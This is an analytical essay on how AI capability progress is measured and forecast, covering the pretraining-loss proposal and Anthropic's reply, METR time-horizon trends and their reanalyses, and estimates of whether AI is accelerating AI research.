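Whether progress sped up in 2024 depends partly on these choices. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90 percent acceleration on the ECI in April 2024 and a 40 percent acceleration in METR's time horizon that October. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found none on an index built from a later version of WeirdML. It suggests that recent training has not focused on WeirdML's conditions, which allow a model only five submissions and no external tools. The essay offers another explanation, that new benchmarks may have exaggerated the gains of the new reasoning models. Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on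 average as earlier ones, and many test reasoning. Some acceleration seems likely, given how much those models improved, but its size is uncertain.

### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026, the choice of measure became a question of safety policy. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5. The logarithm of perplexity is a model's loss, which OpenAI measured after pretraining, the first stage of training. Pachocki proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models' behaviour.

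According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

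Measuring progress by loss gives a very different history from the ECI. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though reasoning models appeared and time horizons grew exponentially. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to later stages of training. The loss trend is itself uncertain because OpenAI tested on a small amount of text and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens.

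Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss trend and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese summary, lists his comparisons with an internal Anthropic capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
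|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. Kaplan's larger concern is that laboratories would respond to such a limit by doing more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Laboratories could also change their loss figures by altering the training recipe or the format of the test. Each laboratory measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare laboratories' trends in loss but not their levels.

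Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against using loss alone, though Pachocki hadn't proposed that. Loss is still useful for growth accounting because it measures pretraining separately. But if a laboratory used loss to measure a whole model, the gains from reinforcement learning would be counted in the residual.

### Conclusions that don't depend on the index

Some conclusions hold with any positive weights. An average lies between its smallest and largest components, so if prices fell in every performance band, the average price fell too. If a new model beats an old one on every kind of problem, it ranks higher under any such weights. The choice of weights can affect the ranking only when each model does better on some kind of problem.

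Comparisons of the resources two models need to reach the same score don't depend on the scale. For example, GPT-5.2 needed roughly one-ninth as many tokens as o4-mini to reach the same score on FrontierMath. That ratio is the same whether one records the score in percentage points or log-odds, because equal scores remain equal on either scale. But it applies only to FrontierMath, and a different mix of problems could change it.

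Statements about the size of a gain are less robust. "Twice as capable" has no meaning on the ECI, and the model's share of an improvement can change when the improvement is measured in percentage points instead of log-odds. Whether there is gradual acceleration can also depend on the scale. For example, a time horizon that doubles every year accelerates when measured in hours but rises steadily when measured in doublings.

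A smooth change of scale preserves the ratio between the slopes just before and just after a sudden change of speed, because it multiplies both by the same number. If OpenAI's loss really began falling seven times as fast in February 2026, the same sevenfold break would appear on any smooth rescaling of loss. That wouldn't show that capability also sped up sevenfold, because models with almost the same loss can differ widely in what they can do.

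## What does this mean for trend claims and forecasts?

A decomposition lets a forecaster project each input separately instead of assuming that everything behind a trend in AI results will keep growing at its past pace. The forecaster raises each input's projected growth factor to the power of its elasticity, then multiplies these terms together with the residual's expected growth factor.

Suppose a laboratory's results grew 8-fold last year while its compute per project grew 16-fold and its human help stayed the same. One decomposition attributes a factor of 4 to compute and 2 to a better model, which implies a compute elasticity of 0.5. Another attributes a factor of 2 to compute and 4 to the model, which implies 0.25. The table shows how much results would grow next year under each decomposition if the model improved by the same factor again.

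| Growth in compute next year | If compute explained 4 and the model 2 | If compute explained 2 and the model 4 | Extending the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0-fold | 4.0-fold | 8-fold |
| 2-fold | 2.8-fold | 4.8-fold | 8-fold |
| 16-fold | 8-fold | 8-fold | 8-fold |
| 64-fold | 16-fold | 11-fold | 8-fold |

All three forecasts agree if compute grows 16-fold again, so the split matters only when that growth rate changes. It must change before long, because at constant prices a project that costs $1 million this year would cost $66 billion after four more years of 16-fold annual growth. Krugman's warning about Singapore rested on the same reasoning.

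The model's factor may also depend on continued growth in training compute. Suppose extra training compute produced half of the model's 2-fold improvement, measured in logarithms. If training compute stops growing, the model contributes only a 1.4-fold improvement next year, and the first forecast for a doubling of project compute falls from 2.8 to 2.0. Scale-dependent algorithms have a similar problem because their advantage grows only while training runs get larger. But AI systems that help with AI research could make the residual grow faster than before.

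### Testing a trend claim

Before projecting a trend, a forecaster should check whether the compute budget stayed fixed, whether the figures include failures, whether human help changed and whether the result holds on another scale. METR's finding that leading models' time horizons double every few months is a good example because METR publishes its data and others have reanalysed it.

METR doesn't fix the budget, so longer horizons partly reflect higher spending. The extra spending seems to have little effect on the trend, which was about as steep in the earlier analysis that capped spending at a fraction of what a human would cost.

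METR counts models' failed attempts, typically scoring eight attempts per task as passes or fails (METR, 2026), but it leaves out people's failures because it bases a task's length on the people who finished it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking people's failures into account raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent. No variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10 percent, because an error that multiplies every horizon by a similar factor moves the trend line up without making it steeper. However, stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and could make the slope wrong. Nobody has been able to test for this bias.

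Nobody helps the agents during a run, so the only human input that could change is the engineers' work on scaffolds.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficult tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Leading models had horizons of about four minutes in early 2024, and o3 reached an hour and a half in April 2025. Some of the apparent acceleration in that period may therefore have come from passing through a range where longer tasks were hardly more difficult.

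The trend also covers a limited range of work. METR updated its estimates in November 2026 and added tasks that require judgment (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The time-horizon trend is a more reliable basis for forecasts about mathematics with computer-checked proofs than for forecasts about choosing research directions.

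### Will the curve level off?

A forecaster can also split a trend into technologies instead of inputs. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, did this with METR's data in February 2026. They modelled the time horizon as

horizon = g₁ · B · (1 + g₂ · R)

B is the capability of the base model, R is the contribution of reasoning training, and g₁ and g₂ are constants. In Ge and colleagues' preferred version, B and R each follow an S-curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off. If one speeds up as the other slows, their product can look like a steady exponential. Ge and colleagues estimated that B grew fastest in November 2024 and that R would grow fastest in June 2026. Their forecast stayed close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattened.

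They also fitted a single S-curve to the horizons and found that its midpoint, in June 2025, had already passed. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the midpoint, and the best horizons at the time were between one and two hours, so the fit implies a ceiling of roughly three or four hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which METR tested the month the paper appeared, had a horizon of about 12 hours.

The S-curves had fitted the earlier data well. In the two-part model, the average squared error was 204 with S-curves and 2,875 with exponentials. But Ge and colleagues measured the fit on the same 15 models they had used to estimate the curves, and they acknowledged that this is a weak test. Epoch AI used a better test in its study of whether progress had accelerated. It compared how well each candidate curve predicted data left out of the fit.

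The best-known reply is Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, which accepts that every exponential must eventually flatten but argues that there is no reason to expect this just when someone analyses it. Its example is the forecasters who predicted year after year that growth in solar power was about to level off. For a process nobody understands, the essay recommends assuming about a 50 percent chance that the trend will last as long again as it already has. Under this rule, if the current era of AI progress began seven years ago, the chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22 percent. The rule ignores inputs, so it is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about them, but not for someone who knows that a budget is about to stop growing.

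Ge and colleagues aimed only to show that METR's data could not rule out a plateau. Another reanalysis, the forum post *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, supports them. It fitted four growth curves to the data, and all four fitted about equally well. The average forecast for reaching a one-month time horizon was September 2028 with steady exponential growth and November 2027 with accelerating growth. The curve with a ceiling almost never reached one month.

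Later data count against the plateau. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports from METR's November update that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons would reach a working month in mid-2027 and a calendar month (720 hours) in early 2028, both earlier than the steady-growth forecast.

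The two-part model allows for this outcome. Ge and colleagues said that a new breakthrough on the scale of reasoning could restart growth, though they left open whether one would arrive. Their decomposition may describe the past correctly, but the forecast plateaus because it assumes that each technology levels off and that nothing replaces it.

### If compute slows down

Forecasts based on inputs avoid this assumption but rely on others. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a figure from a 2025 study of compute slowdowns by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, which attributed 46 percent of the growth in time horizons to better algorithms and the rest to more compute. The paper combines this with METR's earlier estimate that time horizons double every 131 days, or grow 6.9-fold a year.

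The table uses those two figures to calculate the effect of a slowdown. Halving the pace means halving the logarithm of annual growth, so fivefold growth a year, for example, would become 2.2-fold. The times show how long horizons would take to grow from a working week to a working month.

| Growth of compute | Horizon growth per year, algorithms keep their pace | Week to month | Horizon growth per year, algorithms slow with compute | Week to month |
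|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pace | 6.9-fold | 9 months | 6.9-fold | 9 months |
| Half the pace | 4.1-fold | 12 months | 2.6-fold | 18 months |
| None | 2.4-fold | 19 months | None | Never |

The two assumptions about algorithms matter as much as the slowdown itself. The second is plausible because researchers use compute to discover and test algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute, and counts this among the best evidence against a lasting acceleration.

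Another input-based forecast, the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable part of compute spending. The reasoning is sound but limited. Spending on reinforcement learning can grow much faster than total compute spending only while it is a small share of the total. If its share rose from 1 to 50 percent, for example, it would grow 50-fold with no increase in the total, but it could not do so again.

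The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year, though the forecast has another year to run. The forecast combines a prediction about an input with a prediction about how horizons respond to that input, and either could be wrong. Outsiders can't tell whether the input kept growing or something else made up for it, because they don't have figures for how much compute laboratories now use for reinforcement learning.

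### When AI speeds up AI research

One thing that could make up for slower input growth is help from the models themselves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes the main feedback loop. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems get more research done, and that research produces better algorithms. Each step has an elasticity, and the strength of the loop is their product:

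(return to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from better algorithms)

If the product is greater than 1, progress speeds up even when compute and staff stop growing, which the paper calls a self-sustaining acceleration. If the product is less than 1, AI can still speed up research, but the effect weakens with each round.

The paper sets the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Research effort must then grow as fast as efficiency to keep algorithms improving at a constant rate. For the last term, the paper uses Epoch AI's data, which show a model gaining about 6.5 points on the ECI for each unit of log compute, and assumes that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. One ECI point therefore requires an efficiency gain of 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. For progress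 to sustain itself, each additional point must raise research productivity by at least that much. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

The estimate of the actual gain comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. The paper compares this with February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out and studies had not clearly shown any benefit. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9 percent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). This is below the threshold, so the paper concludes that AI progress was probably not yet sustaining itself.

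The paper describes the calibration as very rough, and changing one number at a time shows how easily the conclusion can reverse.

| Assumption | Gain needed per ECI point | Estimated gain per ECI point | Self-sustaining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 15% | 9% | No |
| Engineers are twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% | No |
| The last 8 of the 16 points produced the whole gain | 15% | 19% | Yes |
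| Algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% | 9% | Yes |

All three changes are plausible. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, according to the paper, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold. The paper also says the gain per point has probably risen over time, since early models were little use in research. Tenfold is Epoch AI's best guess for the annual rate of algorithmic progress. The conclusion therefore depends on the size of a residual that researchers have found very hard to measure.

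The loop could also stall after a promising start. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, overall efficiency would only double. In METR's contest to speed up the training of a small language model, agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their results roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. The paper distinguishes narrow capabilities, such as optimising code, from the broad ones that affect the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without the broad ones, and the weak results on METR's judgment tasks make that more plausible.

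### What laboratories could publish

Much of this uncertainty exists because laboratories don't release the relevant figures. The paper asks them to publish:

- the training compute of models released since 2024, to measure algorithmic progress;
- research spending on staff, experiments, running AI models and data, with an index of input prices, because compute gets cheaper while wages do not;
- the share of technical advances that AI produced, and how AI systems perform on real training problems.

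The paper found almost no data on what laboratories spend on running models for their own research. OpenAI has said only that the share of its research compute used for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. If the amount of compute used this way also grew 100-fold, the effect on research effort would depend on how much of research spending it made up. With constant elasticities equal to spending shares, effort would rise by about 5 percent if that share were 1 percent, but by almost 60 percent if it were 10 percent.

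The paper also suggests that laboratories give teams random amounts of staff and experimental compute, but notes that this is expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, or with both. Their guesses could be wrong, but their answer for both would give at least a rough idea of how strongly the two inputs interact.

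### When a better answer counts as efficiency

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models the same feedback but defines its terms differently. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much AI gets done on those tasks per unit of compute. If a new model writes better code with the same compute, the paper counts the gain as efficiency because AI could already do the task, although most people would call the model more capable.

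The distinction matters because the tasks are complements. If only efficiency improves, people eventually become the bottleneck on the tasks AI can't do. If only capability improves, the same compute is spread over more tasks without adding AI labour. The slower of the two therefore sets the long-run pace, and research accelerates by itself only if efficiency and capability each more than double when cumulative research effort doubles.

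An invented case shows how the definition can change a forecast. Suppose that each year research effort grows 2.4-fold, the cost of AI work of a given quality falls 1.8-fold, and better quality on the same tasks is worth another factor of 1.5. A forecaster who counts quality as efficiency finds that efficiency grows 2.7-fold, faster than effort, and predicts that research will accelerate. A forecaster who uses the same data and model but counts quality as capability finds that efficiency grows only 1.8-fold, more slowly than effort, and predicts a slowdown. The extra capability doesn't prevent the slowdown if capability was already growing fast enough.

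The paper estimates that each doubling of research effort raises efficiency by a factor of about 2.1, just above the necessary 2. Capability is well above its threshold. The paper measures capability using time horizons and the distribution of task lengths, which imply that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the research work that still needs people. Research accelerated by itself in 49 percent of simulations that varied all the inputs within published ranges. The paper warns that this figure is not a probability, because the data are too poor to support one. A more reliable finding is that efficiency was the slower margin in 80 percent of the simulations.

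The central estimate also depends on which inputs count as research effort. It counts only research staff, which grows about 2.4-fold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also includes experimental compute and uses threefold growth. At that rate, each doubling of effort would raise efficiency by a factor of only 1.8, and progress would slow.

Treating quality and cost as interchangeable is a strong assumption, because the oldest models would not have matched the newer ones on FrontierMath no matter how much cheap work they did. The paper acknowledges that it leaves out acceleration driven by AI with better research judgment than the best people.

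### Has AI doubled Anthropic's pace?

Anthropic's safety policy now depends on this kind of decomposition. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". To meet it, progress must be at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause must plausibly be AI's automation of that research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

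METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined both questions with access to internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, measured on Anthropic's version of the ECI, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

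If the pace doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI added 0.8 times the old rate, and Anthropic would have progressed at 1.2 times the old rate without it. If the pace rose only 1.4-fold, the same share comes to about 0.3 times the old rate. Even the higher figure would not prove that progress had become self-sustaining, because that requires acceleration with fixed compute and staff. METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration.

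Cotra concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, while Anthropic has said it "may imminently" do so. Cotra's conclusion is reasonable if the central estimates are right. But the first condition fails at 1.4, and the second depends largely on METR's 80 percent figure, which outsiders can't check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.
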